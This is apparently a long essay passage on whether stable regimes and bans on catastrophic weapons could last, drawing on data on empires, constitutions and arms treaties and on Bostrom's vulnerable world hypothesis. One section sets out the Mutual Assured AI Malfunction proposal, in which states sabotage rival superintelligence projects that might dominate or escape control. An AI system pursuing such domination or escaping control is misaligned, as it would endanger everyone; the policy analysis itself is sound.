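Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a stable regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also destabilise a state without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. The case closest to a weapons ban is Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no outside threats, though Finnveden and colleagues claim only that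 one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. A permanent balance between well-defended rivals might also end conquest.

Governments also change because people age and die. A dictator's successor may have different ideas, and in a democracy each generation of voters replaces the last. Medicine might one day stop ageing, and AI systems would not age. It's unclear how much difference this would make. Caplan gives succession great weight, but Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. On that estimate, dictators who did not age would usually still lose power for other reasons.

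New technology can change which values succeed. Agriculture led people to live close together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. Such changes would end at technological maturity, but Finnveden and colleagues think new technology could stop having this effect sooner. If one coalition already dominated the world and could make as many loyal AI systems as it liked, a new invention would be very unlikely to let a powerless group with different values overtake it.

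The remaining source is rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and that could not happen if the government had replaced them with AI systems that reliably shared its goals. Others succeed even against loyal forces, but they would have no chance against a government that was strong enough compared with its population.

An order can last a very long time only if all four dangers end. Suppose each had an independent 1% chance per year of bringing down a government. The government would last about 25 years on average. Removing one danger would raise the average to 34 years, and removing three only to 100. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, so another danger could still keep an order short-lived after these four had ended. But one arrangement could end or reduce several of the dangers together. A world government with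 reliable AI forces would have no foreign enemies, no mortal soldiers and little to fear from rebels.

### Competition between societies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, partly because advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) then named the claim about stability as one of the two weakest parts of his case and admitted that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

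Karnofsky thinks technology could largely remove ageing, natural disasters and the disorder that governments can't monitor. As an extreme example, he imagines a virtual world of digital people (minds that run on computers), whose rulers program it to reset whenever some key feature changes. But a government with total control inside its borders could still face attack from outside, and he sees no particular reason to expect technology to end that threat.

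A government that wants to prevent rebellion must control schools and news media, place spies among the population, and watch its own officials even more closely. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, argued that a society that bears these burdens can lose to outside competitors that do not. This is an objection to the premise that a stable order would rarely collapse. It also applies to a harmless order if its rules are expensive, as when a country gives up profitable biological research and its rivals continue.

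Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might stop. Whoever first used AI to automate science might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, and so take control of the Earth. The major powers, aware of this danger, might agree to divide up the galaxy and leave one another alone. Or space settlements might be much easier to defend than to attack. He says that military competition may or may not last, and that he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it.

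Even if competition continues, the long run could be predictable. Karnofsky thinks the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings might come to fill most of the galaxy, doing little except striving for resources. Hanson accepts that decentralised competition may eventually make one set of values dominant, but in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* he complains that MacAskill confuses this with a single power taking over the world. Competition is therefore a better objection to contingent stability than to stability in general. Values might settle, but selection would determine them, and people's choices would have little effect. A weapons ban would survive in such a world only if the groups that kept it could match or restrain the groups that broke it.

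Hanson also thinks that attempts to prevent this could make matters worse. MacAskill would like institutions to limit competition so that varied values survive and people have time to reflect on them. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under a central authority strong enough to do this than under competition. In the model, people trying to avoid a bad stable order could therefore raise the yearly chance of entering one. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a competent world government that aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might prevent rivals from rising while its residents lived comfortably and cultural drift shrank the population towards extinction. The world would then go from a stable order to extinction without becoming open again.

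### Changing minds and new inventions

Long life does not by itself keep values fixed. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and that software never dies but keeps changing and decaying. Finnveden and colleagues base their argument for lock-in on more than immortality, because they expect AI systems to keep exact copies of their original goals and consult them when in doubt. No firm or city has been able to consult its founders after their deaths, so Hanson's examples leave open whether AI systems could keep their values fixed.

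Many governments would not want to fix their societies in place. Elected officials mostly hope to improve things, and Karnofsky lists this wish as a source of change. But he argues that a society that rejects lock-in keeps getting chances to change its mind, and a few years under leaders who favour lock-in could be enough to fix the society in place permanently. A society could try to prevent this by adopting rules that protect diversity and even enforce some randomness, but it would have to keep those rules themselves stable.

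The idea that societies become harder to change over time is disputed. MacAskill thinks history shows a pattern of early plasticity followed by rigidity, and he compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this pattern contentious. Finnveden and colleagues don't need the pattern, since they expect AI to make the future different from the past, but that leaves them with little historical evidence that the world will settle into a stable state.

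Technological maturity may never arrive either. Inventors often combine existing inventions, so each new one adds to the number of possible combinations. Finnveden and colleagues also count new methods of social organisation as technology, so maturity would require people to run out of new ways to organise themselves as well as new machines. MacAskill answers that change would slow down long before it stopped, because people would already have explored most of the possibilities. A powerful enough institution could also halt research. That would protect it from unwelcome inventions, but if it did so before people had learned to live beyond the Earth, it could last only until the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable, which for plants and animals is one to two billion years away.

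## How long have states, constitutions and weapons treaties lasted?

Researchers have recorded when hundreds of states and constitutions began and ended, which gives a rough idea of how often political arrangements fail. Modern weapons treaties are fewer and more recent, but their histories show in more detail why governments keep or abandon a ban.

### States and empires

Arbesman (2011) found that the lifetimes of 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE roughly fitted an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. In such a distribution, an empire's risk of ending is the same at every age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, got a similar result from 168 empires from the last five thousand years, which lasted 298 years on average, with a median of 210.

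A mean lifespan of 298 years implies that an empire has about a 0.34% risk of ending each year. At that rate, it has a 3.5% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about 3 chances in 10^15 of lasting 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk about 4,800 times lower.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues doubt that a state's risk of ending is the same at every age. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), they applied survival analysis, a method for studying how people's risk of death changes with age, to 324 premodern states. The risk of ending rose over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so few people live past 100, whereas some states have lasted for millennia. Scheffer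 and colleagues found the same pattern in 291 polities from Seshat, a database of past societies, but this check was not fully independent because their main dataset drew partly on Seshat.

The two findings are more compatible than they look. Arbesman noted that two other distributions, the gamma and the log-normal, fitted his data on empires better than the exponential, which he chose because it has only one parameter. A gamma distribution can describe a risk that rises early and then levels off, as in the later study. Part of the early rise may also come from missing data. Historians are more likely to know of a state that lasted fifty years than of one that lasted two, so the datasets probably omit many short-lived states, which makes young states look safer than they were.

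If the rise is real, states may be losing their ability to recover from shocks. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) gives the example of the Pueblo farming societies in what is now the south-western United States, which had crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. Growing inequality, quarrels within the elite and damage to farmland might explain such a pattern, but Scheffer and colleagues left testing these causes to later work.

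None of these studies reports a risk that falls with age. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that a ruler could make an order more durable over time, but past rulers do not seem to have managed this. The best evidence that some did is that Ciliberti's data include two states that lasted around 2,000 years, the Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in what is now Iran. With a constant yearly risk of 0.34%, one would expect only about 0.2 of the 168 states to last that long, so a few may have been much sturdier than the rest.

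That evidence depends heavily on how researchers define a state and its end. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes compiling the data that Scheffer and colleagues used. He left out Elam and 29 other polities that might not have been states or whose dates were too uncertain. He counts Rome's change from republic to empire, and changes of dynasty in China, as the end of a state. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge has prepared a stricter version of Kemp's data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

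The lifespans of states could understate how long a rule can last, because a new dynasty may keep the old laws. They could also overstate it, because a government can drop a rule and stay in power.

### Constitutions

National constitutions resemble a weapons ban more closely, because their drafters write rules meant to bind later governments. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Only 192 were still in force at the end of that period. Governments had replaced 518 and suspended the other 82. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. This implies a risk of about 3.6% per year, roughly ten times the figure for empires. The risk varies widely by region, and the University of Illinois' *Well constituted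 constitutions* (2007) gives a typical life of only about ten years in Africa.

Elkins and colleagues explain why constitutions end by what a country's leader stands to gain. A leader sometimes wants to do something the constitution forbids, such as staying in office for another term, and a war or an economic crisis makes the temptation stronger. If judges and other politicians are likely to resist, the leader may obey the constitution or try to amend it. If amendment is too difficult and resistance is weak, the leader suspends the constitution or has a new one written. The data broadly fit this account. Wars and other crises shortened the life of constitutions, while flexible amendment procedures and an adoption process that people saw as legitimate lengthened it. They estimate that good design can add decades.

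Norway's constitution turned 200 in 2014, when only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had ever reached 100. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton think the constitution's greatest strength is that it is easy to change.

A flexible constitution can survive by giving up provisions that governments no longer want, but a weapons treaty that survived by giving up its ban would no longer protect anyone. Most amendments change little. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.98 between the versions before and after a year of amendments, against 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced. But many small amendments over several centuries could remove whatever the founders cared about most.

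A country can also replace its constitution without changing how it is governed. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2006, but Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian over that period. Colombia, by contrast, changed regime several times under a single constitution.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the usual example of a country that gave up a weapon its soldiers knew to be effective. The best-known account is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths soon made them in large numbers. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to defeat the Takeda clan at Nagashino. The Tokugawa family took control in 1603, and Perrin describes how they gathered the gunsmiths in one town, made them get permission for every order and gradually ordered fewer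 guns themselves. Swords regained their old prestige. This lasted until 1853, when the arrival of American warships showed how far Japan had fallen behind.

Other historians have corrected much of this story. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell argued that the Japanese never gave up the gun. Villagers kept licensed guns to protect their crops from boar and deer, but rarely fired them at officials, even during protests. The shogun (the military ruler) and regional lords kept guns in their armouries, and samurai went on studying gunnery. Both sides used guns heavily in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, a generation after the controls that Perrin describes. Rearmament also began before the Americans arrived. News of China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War alarmed Japanese officials, and the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western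 methods near Edo, now Tokyo, in 1841.

Finnveden and colleagues' claim that Japan almost completely suppressed guns is therefore too strong. The government licensed guns and armies stopped improving them, but guns declined as weapons of war mainly because there was almost no war. After 1638 the Tokugawa faced no major rebellion or invasion for two centuries, so neglecting guns did them little harm. Once Japan had a foreign enemy to fear, guns became worth having again, and the country had enough gunsmiths and gunners to start rearming quickly. The example shows that a government can restrain a weapon for about two hundred years when nobody has much use for it, but it gives little reason to think that the restraint would survive a serious threat.

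### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile purposes, and nearly every country has joined. It has no body to verify compliance. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

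The Soviet Union was one of those five. After signing in 1972, it broke the treaty by expanding its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments could not inspect the site. Western intelligence agencies learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

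Governments then spent six years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, but in 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would put companies' secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. As of late 2026, the convention remains in force and still has no verification body. The US State Department has concluded in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which Russia denies.

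The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. It bans chemical weapons and required members to declare and destroy their stockpiles. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watched the destruction and still visit chemical plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no government has ever done so.

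Inspectors have had more trouble with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun, and OPCW investigators later blamed it for several other attacks. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The government that took power after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 promised to help find and destroy what remained.

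Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. The next year someone used Novichok, a nerve agent first made in the Soviet Union, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is still in force in late 2026, with 193 members.

### Nuclear treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons on the condition that they negotiate towards disarmament, and it bans all other members from acquiring them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these other members are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons.

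In 1968 several governments without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them permanently. The drafters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so gave it a term of 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 members made it permanent without a vote. South Africa had by then dismantled its six nuclear bombs and joined, which made the treaty look stronger.

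North Korea showed how a member could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and in March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal took effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice, said it had to wait only one more day, and left. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the problem, but the other members could not agree on how to make North Korea stop.

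In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined the attacks later that month, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, though its review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side inspected the other's bases and missile factories until 2001, when the inspection period ended. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations too. The United States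 withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile and complaining that China, which had never signed, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and that President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The two governments had already used the one five-year extension allowed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the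 first time in more than half a century.

Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600. Asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the old terms in the meantime, the White House spokeswoman said "Not to my knowledge", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*. American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva later that month. TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* quotes the Chinese ambassador's reply that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China, with its much smaller arsenal, to join three-way talks.

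Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that negotiations on a successor to New START had still not begun.

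### Landmines

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, in force since 1999, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines designed to explode when a person steps on them. Members report on their progress every year, and campaign groups publish independent checks. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

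No member left the Mine Ban Treaty for a quarter of a century. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would withdraw. Each argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made mines necessary for its defence. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

Ukraine is also a member. The convention's drafters foresaw that a country might want to leave during a war, so they provided that its withdrawal would take effect only when the war ended. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead of withdrawing, although the text does not allow for suspension. Other members objected but could not force Ukraine to comply. The convention still has about 160 members in late 2026, but it no longer covers most of the countries on Russia's western border.

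### Why some treaties outlasted others

| Treaty | In force from | Inspections | Notice needed to leave | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Yes | 3 months | In force, without North Korea |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | None | 3 months | In force |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | Until 2001 | 6 months | Ended 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Yes | 90 days | In force |
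| Mine Ban Convention | 1999 | No routine inspections | 6 months | In force; five members left |
| New START | 2011 | Until 2020 | 3 months | Expired |

Inspections did not determine which treaties survived. The INF Treaty and New START gave inspectors the most access to military bases, and both have ended, while the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted over fifty years without inspections. This is partly because governments insist on close inspection for the weapons they depend on most, which are also the weapons they are most likely to want back. Inspections made more difference to whether members complied. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for nearly two decades without inspections, whereas IAEA inspectors in North Korea found within a few months that something was wrong.

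Easy exit clauses have done less harm than one might expect. A member can leave any of these treaties within six months, but very few have. Ukraine's suspension suggests that a stricter clause would not have kept in a country that believed its survival was at stake. Fixed terms had mixed results. New START ended on schedule without either country having to withdraw, but doubtful governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its term was limited to 25 years, and they later made it permanent.

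The usefulness of the weapon explains more. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because its commanders had better ways to fight, and most large armies had come to see poison gas the same way. Mines and medium-range missiles remained useful, and governments went back to them. Usefulness also helps explain why the Rush–Bagot agreement, which Britain and the United States made in 1817 to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, is still in force. The countries on either side of the lakes long ago stopped preparing to fight each other there. But the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme, which shows that governments can disagree about what is useful. A pathogen able to kill everyone would be useless for winning a war, which should make it easier to ban. Yet a government might still want one as a deterrent, and a small group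 might want to use it.

Changes in the balance of power did the most visible damage. China's growing forces weakened the American case for staying in the INF Treaty and for keeping New START's limits, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the countries nearest Russia to leave the mine ban. American warships had a similar effect in Japan, and Elkins and colleagues found that wars and crises also endanger constitutions. If such changes are the main reason bans fail, better inspections would help only a little unless something also prevented the changes or reduced their effects.

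Six treaties are far too few to separate these causes, especially since the same few powers appear in most of them. Governments also managed to agree on all six, so they provide no evidence about weapons for which negotiations failed. The treaties have been in force for a total of about 210 treaty-years, and two have ended, which suggests a risk of about 1% per treaty per year. Even if none had ended, this record could not rule out a yearly risk as high as 1.4% at 95% confidence. By the same test, we would need more than four million treaty-years without a failure to show that a treaty had at least an even chance of lasting a million years.

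The number of years a treaty stays in force is also a lenient measure of its success. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success by that measure, although one of its most powerful members was breaking it from the day it took effect. To succeed, a ban on a weapon that could end civilisation would have to stop everyone, including non-members, from building or using the weapon.

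## Would a lasting ban on catastrophic weapons need a single world authority?

A treaty binds only the governments that join it, and they can leave. A single authority able to inspect and compel all states would solve both problems. The best-known recent argument for something like this starts from the possibility that someone will invent a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb but far easier to make.

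### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Drawn balls cannot be returned to the urn, because society cannot uninvent a technology.

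A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where people could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could close every physics department, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and nobody could collect all the glass. Some people would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or from curiosity.

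His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
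- People and governments have varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That is well short of an existential catastrophe. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

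| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that do a little harm each and enormous harm together | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
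| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users miss | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |

Bostrom thinks that in the "easy nukes" scenario, states would need preventive policing that could intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. The "safe first strike" and "worse global warming" scenarios would require global governance that can make states comply. A pathogen able to kill billions would require both, because a state might refuse to police its own citizens. Neither remedy clearly helps with "surprising strangelets", since even perfectly coordinated states would run an experiment they wrongly believed was safe.

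Global governance in this sense could exist without a world government. Bostrom allows that strong multilateral institutions could provide it, and so could one superpower dominant enough to impose rules in an emergency.

### A camera on everyone

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what preventive policing might require. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI programs interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or police unit. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them.

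He calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. He does not predict that price, but he thinks falling costs may soon make such a scheme affordable. Covering the 2019 population would have cost about $1.1 trillion, which was below 1% of world output only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. He expects savings on crime and ordinary policing to pay for the system.

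The scheme also assumes that preparations for mass destruction take long enough to interrupt and look different from lawful work. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and the programs find every plotter but also wrongly accuse one innocent person in 10,000. Officers would have a hundred innocent suspects for each guilty one. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up suspects at that ratio.

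### Why nearly complete compliance is not enough

Suppose a million people can each make a pathogen that would kill everyone, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing it. Now suppose governments bring some of these people under perfect control.

| Share under control | Chance of a release within a year | Within a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Practically certain |
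| 90% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

If these people were spread evenly across 190 countries and one country refused to take part, the chance of a release within a century would still be 41%. It would be higher if would-be attackers moved there. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, the world would have to average fewer than one uncontrolled person.

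Partial compliance does more good against a weapon that destroys one city at a time, since halving the number of attackers roughly halves the number of cities lost. Even so, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual (the pool of would-be attackers) would cut the total easy-nukes risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon will let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of attackers needed to cause it falls between the old total and the new one.

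### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a world authority over nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. The United Nations had just set up a commission to recommend controls. A panel led by David Lilienthal worked out a scheme while advising a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. The panel's most influential scientist was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

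Their report, published that March, argued that inspections alone would fail because, if countries ran their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended to do with the output. The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries could do less dangerous work, such as medical research, under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, its rivals would have plants nearby too.

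President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the scheme. Baruch kept the authority but added penalties, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report had barely discussed. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

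Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, destroy existing bombs within three months, and discuss controls later. He refused to give up the veto. Each plan would have exposed the other side during the changeover. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to an authority in which America's friends would probably hold a majority, while the United States kept its bombs for an unstated period. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether others were building bombs.

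In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not pass the Security Council against Soviet opposition, and the commission suspended its work in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

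People still disagree about whether Baruch's stand on the veto wrecked the plan. Acheson thought the clause was pointless, because a great power that seized nuclear plants would be close to starting a war, and no voting rule would settle that. But dropping the clause would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and his negotiators also objected to international ownership and intrusive inspection.

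If it had worked, the authority would have prevented a safe first strike, because no state would have had bombs to strike with. But its control depended on uranium being scarce and enrichment plants being large. Owning the uranium and the plants would not have helped if bombs could be made from glass and batteries.

### Joint enforcement by a few great powers

A few strong states could enforce a ban together without creating an authority above themselves. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt wanted the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China to act as "Four Policemen" who would keep the peace and stop other countries from rearming. The permanent seats on the UN Security Council are what remains of that idea.

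Rivals have sometimes cooperated in this way. In August 1977 Soviet satellites spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and South Africa abandoned the test after several governments put pressure on it. The pressure prevented a visible test, but South Africa continued its weapons programme and built its bombs in secret.

Joint enforcement could work against easy nukes if each power policed its own people and together they forced every other country to do the same. The powers could also deal with worse global warming by cutting their own emissions and penalising countries that did not. Safe first strike is harder to prevent because the enforcers are the ones who might attack. If there are only two powers, nobody is left to punish the one that cheats, and if there are three, the other two must be stronger together and willing to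 fight. MacAskill tries to solve this by suggesting that both sides build a treaty into their military AI.

The group must also stay together. If each of three powers had a 1% chance per year of leaving, the arrangement would have only an even chance of lasting 23 years. Adding members makes the group stronger against outsiders but also makes it more likely that one will leave.

### Deterrence by sabotage

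States could also prevent a dangerous project by threatening to wreck it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this idea to superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system might use it to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. Since both outcomes threaten other states' survival, Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable any project that comes close to building one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

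The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would first learn what a rival was building. Agents and hackers could then secretly sabotage its training runs, and if that failed, governments could openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling systems or power supply. Bombing data centres would be one of the last steps. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to announce these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a wider war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to preserve nuclear deterrence. States could add inspections and jointly controlled off-switches.

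They think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and because states will break treaties that are not backed by force. For similar reasons, Baruch had argued for penalties.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, since rivals have trouble seeing one another's progress, identifying an attacker and being sure that they can retaliate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has defined a red line that states could recognise and monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Even small gaps would let some projects through. If spies found 90% of forbidden projects and saboteurs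 stopped 90% of those, 19% would succeed, and the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be 57%.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they feared for their survival, so governments should try to make the standoff stable. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that the threat would remain effective for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence would be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say the standoff is not meant to last for decades.

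Sabotage mainly addresses the safe-first-strike type. Bostrom's possible real example is a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or let a more reckless rival overtake it. The threat of sabotage makes racing less attractive. It also gives some protection against hidden dangers of the strangelet type, because the most worried power can stop an experiment that everyone else thinks is safe. It does nothing about the worse-global-warming type, which has no single project to attack.

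Deterrence also cannot stop people who do not care about retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a separate policy for terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would guard the files that contain the most capable models and track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Since smugglers can use any country with weak controls, the great powers would have to enforce this policy together.

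### Making defence cheaper than attack

Defence-dominance means that holding territory or assets takes far fewer resources than seizing them. If it lasted, states could survive without a common ruler or a ban, because catastrophic weapons would achieve little.

Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that detect outbreaks early. But he doubts this would be enough if attackers still had the advantage over defenders at technological maturity. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers already have the advantage in some fields. An engineered pathogen can spread before anyone develops a cure, and power grids often run software that nobody has updated for years.

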